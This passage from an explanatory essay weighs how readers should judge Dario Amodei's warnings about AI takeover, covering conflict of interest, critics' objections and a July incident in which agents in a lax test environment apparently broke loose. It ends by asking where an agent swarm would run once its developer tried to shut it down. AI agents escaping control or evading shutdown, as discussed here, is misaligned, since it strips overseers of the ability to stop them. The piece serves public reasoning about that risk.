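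Readers can just as easily go wrong by dismissing Amodei because of what he stands to gain. A conflict of interest can make him equally likely to give a warning whether it is true or false, in which case a reader who gave it a 10% chance of being true should stay at 10%. To go down to 1%, the reader would have to think Amodei much more likely to give the warning if it were false than if it were true. His interests also affect only how far to take his word, and don't weaken any reasons he gives that other people can check.

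Trump's talk of a conspiracy concerns only motives. Notch's complaint is better because it addresses the evidence, objecting that Amodei doesn't show the steps from the idea to reality. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the July agents did what their training had rewarded, in a test environment with extremely lax security. If he is right, the attack is weaker evidence of agents breaking free on their own, but a developer could still make the same mistakes with a stronger model.

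Readers who can't judge the technical evidence can still check whether each side answers the other's objections. Goldman considers this a fair but inconclusive sign of expertise, and warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. Amodei's September essay gives few specifics about how a takeover would work. He still has to explain where a swarm would run once its developer tried to shut it down, and the security experts still have to explain what would stop it if the developer didn't notice for nine days.
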